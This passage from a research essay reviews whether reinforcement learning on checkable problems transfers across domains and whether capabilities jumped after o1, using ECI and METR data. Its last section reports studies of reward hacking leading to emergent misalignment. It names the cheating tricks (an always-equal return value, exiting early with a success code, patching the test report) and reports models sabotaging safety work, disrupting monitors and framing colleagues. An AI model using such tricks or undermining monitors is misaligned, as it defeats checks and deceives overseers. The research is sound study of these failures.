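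With those cautions, the experiments partially support claim 1 and count against claim 1a, at least for models of this size. Training in one subject improves performance in some others, but the gains follow similarities between subjects and don't appear in all subjects at once.

### What the model knew beforehand

Transfer also depends on what a model learned before reinforcement learning started. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained small models repeatedly on eight mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a general-purpose model, gained 32.1 points on a standard mathematics benchmark and 7.0 points on a set of hard science questions. A version with extra mathematics in its pretraining gained 10.5 points on the science questions. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the same eight problems gained 10.8 points in mathematics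 and 3.9 in science.

Eight mathematics problems can't teach a model much science. Even more surprisingly, Rahman's group trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, also with extra mathematics in its pretraining, on eight puzzles about graphs (networks of connected points), and its mathematics score rose by 21 points. The model must already have had most of that ability, and the training made it use it more often.

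The Llama model reached nearly its highest training reward after 55 steps, whereas the Qwen model with extra mathematics took 302. Llama's speed was a bad sign, because many of its correct answers followed reasoning that didn't support them, which suggests that it had memorized the answers. In another test, Rahman's group replaced some of the answer keys with wrong answers. Llama's training reward rose along almost the same curve however many keys were wrong, so it was learning whatever the grader accepted.

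Rahman's group fixed this before reinforcement learning began. They trained the base version of Llama on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then fine-tuned it on 43,500 problems with full reasoning written out. After both steps, reinforcement learning on eight problems produced large gains in mathematics that carried over to science. Fine-tuning on the reasoning examples without the extra text helped modestly. When the model received the extra text but was fine-tuned only on final solutions, reinforcement learning on eight problems did not work. Rahman and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is the last stage of a process "whose success is largely determined before RL begins".

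This result doesn't necessarily contradict Huan's finding that supervised fine-tuning damages a model. Rahman's group used fine-tuning as preparation and then tested mathematics and science, so it would have missed any harm to tasks like writing emails.

Causal reasoning follows a similar pattern. Researchers trained and tested Qwen models of 3 to 32 billion parameters on questions about networks of causes and effects. Each question was about what tends to occur together, what would follow from an intervention, or what would have happened if something had been different. Reinforcement learning on one type of question carried over to other types better than supervised fine-tuning did, but only for some combinations of model size and training question, and only if the model was already competent enough at the start.

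These results suggest that reinforcement learning on checkable problems mostly transfers a way of working, such as reasoning at length before answering, which helps in a new subject to the extent that pretraining covered it. The pattern fits Byrnes's description of reasoning training as a thin layer on top of imitation. This dependence on pretraining doesn't limit transfer much in practice, because pretraining covers nearly every subject that people write about.

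### New abilities or more reliable ones

If a model already had the abilities, then reinforcement learning may only make them more reliable. Researchers test this by giving the original model many attempts. They use a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a single problem on which each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

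pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Here 1 − p is the chance that one attempt fails, and (1 − p)^k is the chance that all k attempts fail. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. With a large k, pass@k shows which problems a model can solve at least occasionally, and *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) calls this the model's coverage.

Suppose a benchmark has two problems. The base model (before reinforcement learning) solves problem A in 5% of its attempts and problem B in 0.5%. After training, it solves A in 60% of attempts and never solves B.

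| Attempts per problem | Base model, A | Base model, B | Base model, average | Trained model, A | Trained model, B | Trained model, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.5% | 2.75% | 60% | 0% | 30% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 4.9% | 22.5% | 99.99% | 0% | 50% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 39.4% | 69.4% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 99.3% | 99.7% | 100% | 0% | 50% |

With one attempt, the trained model's average success rate is about eleven times the base model's. But its average can never pass 50%, because after training it can no longer solve one of the two problems, however many attempts it gets. The base model overtakes it at 36 attempts and almost certainly solves both problems within 1,000.

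*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that the curves also cross in real models. It compared base and trained versions of several models, with up to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained versions scored higher with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. On a hard mathematics exam, one trained model led by nearly 30 points with one attempt but eventually fell behind as the number of attempts grew.

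Because a base model given hundreds of attempts might guess some answers, Yue's group read the chains of thought for the hardest problems each model had solved. On one set of school-level problems, 24 of the base model's 25 solved problems had at least one sound chain of thought, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. The curves also crossed in programming, where guessing is nearly impossible because a solution has to pass every test. The group concluded that the trained models' reasoning comes from the base model and stays within the base model's limits. Byrnes relied on a finding of this kind when he estimated that reasoning training adds only about ten bits.

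Yue and colleagues found that, by contrast, supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions could let a model solve problems it previously could not, because the stronger model supplied solutions the weaker one would not have produced.

### Gains hidden by losses

A model can learn to solve some problems during training while losing others, so an overall fall in pass@k doesn't prove that training added nothing. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) counts both. After ordinary training with GRPO, a model could no longer solve 6.3% of the problems its base model could solve, but it solved 5.4% that the base model had not, so a single total would show only a small loss.

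Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, explain why losses are so common. Training usually gives a model about 8 attempts per problem. If one succeeds, the model's success rate is probably near one in eight, which makes it practically certain to solve the problem within 256 attempts. More training on that problem can't improve pass@256, but it can make the model favor the solutions it already finds most often over rarer ones that other problems might need.

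Chen's group saw this in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained for 20 passes over the same mathematics problems. Between the 5th and the 20th pass, its accuracy on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its pass@256, the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the base model had never solved in 256 attempts became solvable early in training, but the model stopped solving a larger number.

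The group then let the model learn only from problems on which all 8 attempts had failed. In the earlier worked example, the model learned nothing from such problems because every attempt had earned the average reward. Chen and colleagues give a wrong answer a reward of −1 instead of 0, so 8 failures can still make the model less likely to repeat what it tried. With this change, pass@256 rose above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that reinforcement learning can expand the range of problems a model can solve, though it required a change from normal practice.

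A model that never solves a problem in 256 attempts may still be able to solve it occasionally. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts on average, it has only about a 23% chance of solving the problem within 256. Some of the apparently new abilities may therefore have been rare ones that the model already had. Yue and colleagues acknowledge the opposite problem, that with an astronomically large number of attempts even random typing would produce a correct proof. Any claim about what a model could already do depends on how many attempts the researchers gave it.

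*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) examines where in a chain of thought the loss of variety occurs. It uses the Countdown game, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player can make 22 from 3, 5 and 7 by starting with 3 × 5 and adding 7, or by starting with 7 and adding 3 × 5. A program can list every solution, so the experimenters could measure what share of them a model still finds. Reinforcement learning reduced that share by as much as 67%, and the loss happened at the first step. The trained models had stopped trying certain openings, although they could still carry out the calculations that followed them. Blending the later layers of a trained model with those of an earlier version recovered much of the variety, with no loss of accuracy.

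Narrowing is partly a result of how developers train. Yu, Jang and Yu (2026), in *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR*, got higher pass@k on mathematics by changing how the model explores during training. Its attempts branch like a tree, and the amount of exploration depends on how hard the problem is. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) is more cautious. It treats the ordinary method as good for making existing solutions more reliable, but argues that finding new ones takes something more, such as search, tools or examples from a stronger model.

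### When reliability amounts to a new ability

New abilities become hard to distinguish from more reliable ones on long tasks. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a chain of reasoning falls exponentially with its length, because an error at any step can ruin the result. Suppose a problem takes 50 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time. If the errors are independent, the model solves the problem about once in 70,000 attempts. If practice on easier problems raises the success rate at each step to 99%, it succeeds about 60% of the time. The model can then solve a problem that was practically out of reach, without having learned any new kind of step.

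This makes Yue's result less reassuring. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is right, but a user benefits only if something can pick out the right attempt. A proof checker can do this in mathematics, but nobody can do it for a business negotiation, where there may be only one attempt. Raising an ability's success rate from one in a thousand to 60% would turn it from nearly useless to useful there. Claim 1 concerns what a system can do in a new domain, even if the base model already had the ability. Byrnes's version of the turn requires more, because it depends on building new knowledge.

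Longer training may also extend the model's reach in Yue's sense. Tu and colleagues describe ProRL, a project that trained a model for much longer than usual, with periodic resets and a penalty for drifting too far. Its developers reported solutions that sampling from the base model did not produce, with the largest gains on problems where the base model had done poorly. Tu and colleagues also describe a training method that gives extra reward to unlikely correct solutions, which improved theorem proving over many attempts. They conclude that both sides have evidence, and that the result depends on the strength of the base model, the design of the reward and how researchers measure success. Yue's group itself named longer training and repeated interaction with an environment as ways past the limit it had found.

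### From small models to frontier systems

The most obvious difference between these experiments and a frontier system (one of the most capable models of its time) is the amount of training. Huan's run took 140 steps and each of Hu's main runs took 625, whereas R1-Zero's took 10,400. A short run on a small model could easily miss abilities that take a long time to develop. But Hu's group found that the gap between mathematics and other subjects widened during training, then leveled off, so more practice in one subject did not by itself bring more transfer.

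Frontier models also start from much stronger base models. Transfer in Rahman's experiments depended on pretraining, so frontier models may well transfer more than the small models did. Hu and colleagues found no clear improvement in transfer with size, but they could compare only a few related models, and in one family the larger version had a different base model.

Tu and colleagues put factual questions to DeepSeek-R1 and to DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model from the same family without R1's reasoning training. On the questions that both attempted, V3 was 27.5% accurate and R1 was 34.6% accurate. R1 also left far fewer questions unanswered, 81 compared with 480, and its stated confidence matched its accuracy better. Among 32-billion-parameter Qwen models, the one trained with reinforcement learning answered many more questions but was no more accurate on the shared ones. A mathematics checker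 doesn't reward factual recall, so the DeepSeek result looks like transfer in a larger model. But R1 also went through supervised fine-tuning and training with learned rewards, and any of these stages could have caused the improvement.

Breadth is the hardest difference to deal with, because frontier developers train on many kinds of task at once and the small studies mostly isolate one. Hu's group trained a model on a mixture of mathematics, programming and knowledge questions. It gained 1.91 points on programming and lost points on the other two. However, the group kept the total at about 40,000 problems, so each subject got a third of the practice it had received in the separate runs. The experiment shows the effect of dividing a fixed amount of practice, whereas companies can add new subjects without reducing practice on the old ones.

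According to Tu and colleagues, models get better at skills that pretraining covers poorly, such as logic puzzles and reasoning about tables, when they practice them directly. A company could therefore build a broadly capable system by training it on one checkable subject after another, even if little skill transferred between subjects. Such a system would not confirm claim 1, because its abilities would depend on which subjects its developers chose.

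Outsiders can't easily tell these possibilities apart in the strongest models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the base models behind their leading systems, so outsiders can't give a base model a thousand attempts at a problem and compare its answers with the finished model's. The companies also don't list every subject they train on. A high score in law could come from practice on legal questions, from pretraining on legal text that reasoning training made easier to use, or from a general skill learned in mathematics. Any of the three could also explain why scores in different subjects tend to rise together from one frontier model to the next.

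## Did capabilities jump, or rise along a steeper trend?

Claim 1b of the DeepMind breakdown is that capabilities generalize in a discrete transition. If reasoning training caused such a transition, capability measures that cover the years before and after September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1, should show a break.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The broadest of these measures is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score per model. Epoch AI estimates how hard each benchmark is using models tested on several of them, and gives each model the score that best fits its results. The scale is arbitrary, according to Globaia, a site that charts the data. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only the differences between scores are meaningful.

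The table shows the highest score of any model released by each date. The scores up to o1 come from a table Epoch AI compiled on September 1, 2026, and the last score comes from its later page on GPT-6 Astra.

| Period | Record at start and end | Days | Points gained | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 14, 2023) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 20, 2024) | 126.2 → 130.0 | 464 | 3.8 | 3 |
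| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1 (December 17, 2024) | 130.0 → 142.7 | 180 | 12.7 | 26 |
| o1 to GPT-6 Astra (September 3, 2026) | 142.7 → 167 | 625 | 24.3 | 14 |

The yearly rate is the gain divided by the length of the period in years, so the middle row is 12.7 ÷ (180/365), or about 26 points per year. The record rose slowly for fifteen months, quickly for six, and then at an intermediate pace for almost two years. The gain in the fast six months came in two steps of about 6 points each, when o1-mini came out in September 2024 and when the full o1 followed in December.

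Steps of that size also appear within single model families. DeepSeek-V3 scored 133.1 in December 2024, and R1, which DeepSeek built from the same base model, scored 139.7 less than a month later. In July 2025, Alibaba released two versions of Qwen3-235B, one that reasons at length and scored 144.8, and another that scored 139.0. The reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, Google's first attempt, scored only a point above the ordinary version.

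Epoch fits two straight lines to the whole period, one through the record-setting reasoning models and one through the record-setting non-reasoning models. The reasoning line rises by 14 points a year and the non-reasoning line by 6. In September 2024 the reasoning line was already 4.7 points higher, which is about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning line's rate. The lines' margins of error overlap in that month, so the exact size of the step is uncertain.

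In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the shape more formally by comparing eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola that goes to infinity at a finite date. For each of four measures of capability, Epoch fitted each curve to the early data, checked its predictions against later scores, then added one more data point and repeated the process. On three of the measures, the best predictor was a pair of separate lines, with reasoning models starting higher and then improving two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well on any one measure, so the data are also compatible with acceleration without a jump.

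Reasoning training may not explain all of the speedup. Companies also began using more computing power per answer in the same few months, and Epoch AI says it can't cleanly separate the two changes. In Epoch's table, models without reasoning training also improved faster. Their scores rose from 130.0 in June 2024 to 137.6 for GPT-4.5 in February 2025, or about 11 points a year. This fits an earlier Epoch analysis that dated the acceleration to April 2024, five months before o1.

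### What the index cannot show

Epoch refits the whole index when it adds models or benchmarks, which can change a score by more than a point. GPT-5.5 Pro's score was 159 when Epoch first published it in the spring of 2026, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI Confirms GPT-5.5 Pro at ECI 159*, and 161.7 in the September table. An error that large in Astra's score would put the last row of the table above anywhere from 12.6 to 15.8 points a year. The same error in o1's score would put the middle row between 20 and 31. Neither error would change the order of the three periods.

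Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has a unit that always represents the same amount of improvement, as one degree Celsius always represents the same difference in temperature. Benchmarks can usually show which model is better, but not by how much. If so, a bend in the trend line could come from the scale, because points around 140 may be easier to gain than points around 128.

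GPT-4.5, the last and best of the older models without reasoning training, came out five and a half months after o1-mini and scored about the same. However much ability a point represents, reasoning training brought that level of ability forward by about half a year. This is a real step, but a small one compared with the leap that Soares described.

The index also dates each model by its release, so it leaves out the months when only OpenAI could see o1's progress.

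### Time horizons

METR measures capability in hours and minutes, which are easier to interpret than index points. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and ran models on the same tasks. It then fitted a curve of each model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time, and took the horizon to be the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

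In January 2026 METR moved to a larger set of tasks. On the new set, GPT-4 (March 2023) had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) 320 minutes. METR (2026) estimates that the horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, which multiplies it by 3.6 in a year. The estimated doubling time is 131 days counting from 2023 (a 7-fold increase per year) and 89 days counting from 2024 (a 17-fold increase per year). On the old tasks, the estimate from 2023 was 165 days.

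Some of the measured acceleration came from METR's change of tasks. The new tasks lowered its time horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper. In March 2026, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* corrected a modelling assumption, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut to the estimate for Opus 4.5 would only lengthen the doubling time between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5 from about 113 days to about 130.

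*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) later found the same pattern. It allowed for METR's uncertainty about how long each task takes people, and for the fact that some people failed the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

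William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a flaw in METR's time-horizon curve that bears on whether capabilities jumped. METR assumed that each tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian dropped that assumption and re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 models. Between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI, but outside that range difficulty grew roughly as METR had assumed. An AI's time horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

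The models crossed that easy stretch between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when reasoning training arrived, so the scale may have produced some of the apparent burst in 2024. But horizons kept doubling about every four months after the models had left the easy stretch, so the scale can't explain all of the steeper trend.

By the spring of 2026, METR's tasks had become too easy for the models. METR estimated a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that it could not measure reliably above that. When a model succeeds at nearly every task, the estimate of where its success rate falls to 50% depends on only a few long tasks.

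METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), draws on tests of public models and reports rapid improvement that is becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing *MIT Technology Review*, reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially. So no measure has yet shown the trend levelling off, and the most recent part of the trend rests on the newest tasks.

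### Why the first gains were cheap

In October 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord offered an explanation for the fast start and concluded from it that progress would slow. His argument begins with two charts that OpenAI published with o1, both of which show accuracy on the AIME rising with computing power. On the first, using 100 times more computing power for reinforcement learning raised accuracy from about 33% to 66%. On the second, using 100 times more for inference, the computing power that the finished model uses to produce its answers, raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%.

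The second slope is half as steep, so a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning improves performance about as much as letting the model write three times as many tokens. Getting from 20% to 80% by training alone would take 10,000 times more computing power. Ord thinks reinforcement learning helped o1 mainly by teaching it to make good use of chains of thought about 30 times longer.

Despite this poor rate of return, scaling up reinforcement learning was cheap at first because companies started from almost nothing. If reinforcement learning costs 1% as much as pretraining, ten times more of it raises the total training bill from 1.01 to 1.1 units. Once the two cost the same, ten times more raises the bill from 2 units to 11, a 5.5-fold increase. A chart xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company had reached this point, and Ord thought the other leading companies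 were close. He estimated that matching the gain from one generation of GPT models to the next would take about a million times more reinforcement learning. That is out of reach, so he expected increases in computing power to bring less progress than before.

This did not happen in the first year after he wrote it. The ECI record rose from 150.3 in early October 2025 to 167 eleven months later, a rate of about 18 points a year. Part of that rise was a return to trend, because the October record was about 2 points below Epoch's fitted line, but the line didn't flatten.

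Progress at Anthropic may even have sped up. The company tracks its models on its own version of Epoch's index, and METR spent eleven weeks studying it. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change, and attributed most of it to the use of AI in research. Outsiders can't fully check this reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

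Public data are consistent with a frontier that kept its usual pace while Anthropic's released models caught up with it. Epoch's table has Claude Opus 4.5 about 4 points below the fitted line in November 2025 and Claude Fable 5 half a point above it the following June, a gain of about 23 points a year. Mowshowitz, who accepts METR's estimate, grants in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone would support only a single step at Mythos. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on Anthropic's unreleased models.

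None of this refutes Ord's arithmetic, which covers the return on computing power but not gains from better methods or AI assistance. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks part of the recent speed-up came from reinforcement learning making progress easier. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's January figures, forecasts the slowdown Ord expects for 2026 or 2027, so it could still prove right. Reinforcement learning started with little computing power, which explains why the fastest half-year came first and suggests that companies can't repeat it with the same method.

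### Scores that leap

Scores on some individual benchmarks have not risen steadily. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, recorded a best score of 0.5% around the benchmark's release in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in September, or 99.9% with a different harness (the software that connects a model to the test). Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch's set of research-level mathematics problems, rose from about 5% at its launch in July 2025 to 98% fourteen months later.

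A steady rise in ability can produce jumps like these. Epoch built its mathematics index on a standard formula from the theory of exams:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a sets how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Well below or above that point, extra ability barely changes the chance, which stays near 0% or 100%. If most questions on a test are about equally hard, the test score follows this S-shaped curve.

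The ECI can be used as θ to test whether this accounts for Tier 4. With b set to 156 and a to 0.35, the formula matches Astra's score and predicts about 11% for a model with an ECI of 150. The other rows are then a test of the curve. The reported scores come from OpenAI for Astra, MindStudio for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and AI Catalog for the other two.

| Model | ECI | Score from the formula | Reported Tier 4 score |
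|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 | 2% | near zero |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 11% | 10–20% |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 72% | about 75% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 91% | 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 167 | 98% | 98% |

The fit is close, and on this curve a score climbs from 10% to 90% over 12.6 index points, which takes about eleven months at 14 points a year. Tier 4 scores therefore rose dramatically in a year when the index grew at its ordinary rate. The test isn't independent, though, since Epoch builds the index partly from mathematics benchmarks. The scores may also mix two versions of Tier 4. Tech Jack Solutions reported a score of only 40% for GPT-5.5 Pro in the spring, far below the 88% that the formula predicts. In June Epoch corrected errors that had affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and some of the rise may have come from those corrections.

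ARC-AGI-3 fits less well. A curve through the March and September scores predicts about 11% for Claude Opus 5, which got 30%. Models improved faster on these environments in the spring and early summer of 2026 than their general scores suggest, perhaps because developers had a new test to aim at. Astra's two scores from the same day show that the harness matters as much as months of progress on this test.

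The most abrupt result is in the length of tasks models can complete without writing a chain of thought. *Think Fast* used data up to April 2026 to forecast a 50% horizon of about 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, by the same group, puts Astra at 15 to 40 minutes in September 2026. Astra also scored 83% on Tier 4 without a chain of thought, according to MindStudio. Ord had credited most of the gains from reasoning training to longer chains, but longer chains can't explain gains measured without any.

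The estimate is rough, with a plausible range from 8 minutes to an hour, because Astra scored close to the maximum on the test. Most of that range is also where Fithian found that METR's tasks hardly get harder as they get longer. If the same is true of this test, a model would get through that range quickly with only a modest gain in ability. Still, a forecast that was off by years only months after its last data point is better evidence for claim 1b than any saturated benchmark.

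### When a gradual gain matters suddenly

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a smooth curve can still cross a threshold. The same S-shaped arithmetic applies to ordinary work. Suppose a researcher has a four-hour task, and explaining it to an AI agent and checking the result takes her an hour. If the agent fails, she does the task herself. With a success rate of p, she spends 1 + 4 × (1 − p) hours on average, so the agent saves time only if p is above 25%.

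OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that agents' success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, which crosses that threshold. At 23%, the researcher would spend 4.1 hours with the agent and do better without it, while at 46% she would spend about 3.2. The hour of checking is an invented figure, and a longer check would raise the threshold, but anyone who can do the work alone has one.

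A person can therefore switch to delegating within weeks while the agents' success rate rises steadily. Agent use at OpenAI is rising much faster than the success rate. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, 62% more than in September. New models or company policy could also explain that increase. Even when people start delegating suddenly, the time they save grows gradually from zero.

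The worry about dangerous abilities has the same form. An AI that improves a little each month may go from rarely defeating a security team to usually defeating it, and the people responsible care more about that outcome than about the AI's average score. A capability overhang, in which one missing skill holds back the others, would make the change sharper. But if abilities arrive at different times, researchers have a chance to study each one before the set is complete.

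A threshold is more sudden when it is narrow relative to the pace of progress. If a dangerous ability followed the same curve as Tier 4, people would have about eleven months between a system that succeeds one time in ten and one that succeeds nine times in ten. But people can track a mathematics score throughout its rise, while nobody can run a takeover attempt a hundred times to measure the success rate. Thresholds make smooth progress less reassuring, but the progress is still smooth, so they support Soares's fears more than his claim of a discrete leap in the abilities themselves.

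### Whether abilities moved together

One steep trend is not enough to support Claim 1a, that capabilities in different domains generalize at the same time. The two main measures, ECI and METR's time horizon, agree with each other. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that 5 ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's horizon at an 80% success rate. If ECI rises 14 points a year, the horizon doubles every 130 days, which is almost exactly METR's figure for the 50% horizon since 2023. A common factor seems to drive both.

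But both measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Epoch warns that the acceleration may be narrower than the headline suggests. Its fourth measure in the April study came from WeirdML, a benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Progress on WeirdML did not accelerate, and one straight line fitted best. Epoch thinks this may be because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions, though Epoch had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

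METR's November update points the same way. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR staff judged none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks depend on judgement, and McLaughlin predicted in 2024 that reinforcement learning would struggle to teach it.

Computer use falls somewhere in between. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary software, OpenAI reports 72.6% for Astra and 65.7% for its July predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra needed about half the time per task. Astra's ratio of successes to failures was about 1.4 times Sol's. On Tier 4, the same 6-point difference in the index would multiply that ratio by 8. Scores always rise more slowly on a test that mixes easy and hard tasks, so part of the contrast comes from how the tests are built.

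In cybersecurity, by contrast, results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, exceeded the earlier trend in 2026. High scores in this field also need careful interpretation. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra scored 100% on one benchmark but 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities, some of which the model may have seen in training.

The differences are just as large within a single company's research. OpenAI's agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% that involved launching one, and 25% that involved writing code to serve models to users. Naam uses such data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate progress. He calculates that agents reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the agents' favor, and 9 minutes at Google. The METR time horizons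 estimated from ECI scores are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

Naam has a good explanation for much of the gap. Benchmarks favor tidy tasks that a program can grade, and METR times capable people who may be new to a problem, while an expert could finish the same task up to ten times faster. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts had projected. That is compatible with a success rate that doubled on tasks of two to four hours, because agents got much better at tasks they sometimes finish, while the tasks they finish reliably are still short.

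## Does good behaviour carry over when reasoning training extends capabilities?

Steady gains in ability are reassuring only if good behaviour keeps pace. Claim 2 of the DeepMind breakdown is that it won't, because alignment methods that worked on weaker systems will fail once capabilities generalise. Nobody can test this on a system that has gone through a sharp left turn, but researchers can test a smaller version by using reinforcement learning to teach a model one thing, then measuring how it behaves in situations the training didn't cover.

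### Cheating that spreads

Interest in this question grew out of an experiment with a different kind of training, in which Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o only on examples of insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and argued for eradicating humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour.

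Betley's group supplied the bad examples, but a model can produce its own during reasoning training, because a trick that passes the check earns the same reward as an honest solution. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic examined what happens after a model learns such tricks, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They trained a model on coding tasks from the company's real training process.

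The Anthropic group first made sure that the model knew how to cheat. Golechha, Black and Bloom, who later repeated the experiment in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, say the group did this either by explaining the tricks in the prompt or by training the model on invented documents, such as news articles and blog posts, that mentioned them. The first of the three tricks returns an object that counts as equal to anything, so every comparison with the right answer succeeds. The second ends the program with a success code before the tests can check anything. The third plants a file that changes the test report to "passed".

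Reinforcement learning then taught the model to use the tricks. At about the same point in training, the model also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, including attempts to sabotage AI safety work, according to a summary in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026). This timing suggests that learning to cheat caused the wider change. Anthropic also found that the invented documents about the tricks did not measurably worsen the model's behaviour on their own, which points to the same conclusion.

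One explanation is that training changes the model's view of its own character. Golechha and colleagues describe it as a step from "I am a model doing bad things" to "I am a bad model". On this account, the harm should depend on how the model interprets cheating, and a fix called inoculation prompting relies on this. Developers tell the model during training that it should cheat, so that cheating counts as following instructions and implies nothing about its character. Anthropic found that a version of this fix reduced the wider misbehaviour even though the model could cheat in its training environment.

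The Anthropic group planted the knowledge of the tricks, so its experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training would lead to the same result. The planting is realistic in one respect, because people write about reward hacking online and their writing can easily end up in pretraining data.

### Repeating the experiment on open models

Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute had no access to Anthropic's model or the details of its training, so they used four open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, two from the Olmo 3 family and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS. They chose programming problems so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of them, which left few honest successes to compete with the tricks.

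When the prompt described ways to cheat and told the models not to use them, all four learned to use them anyway in most runs. When the models had only read the invented documents, both Olmo models learned to cheat but neither GPT-OSS model did.

The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. The table gives the share of answers that a strict grader marked as misaligned on four tests. The two rows for models that learned the tricks from the prompt come from the group's list of its worst runs in that setting.

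| Model and source of the tricks | Open-ended questions | Questions about alignment | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, documents, run 1 | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, documents, run 2 | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, documents, run 1 | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, documents, run 2 | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15% | 15% |
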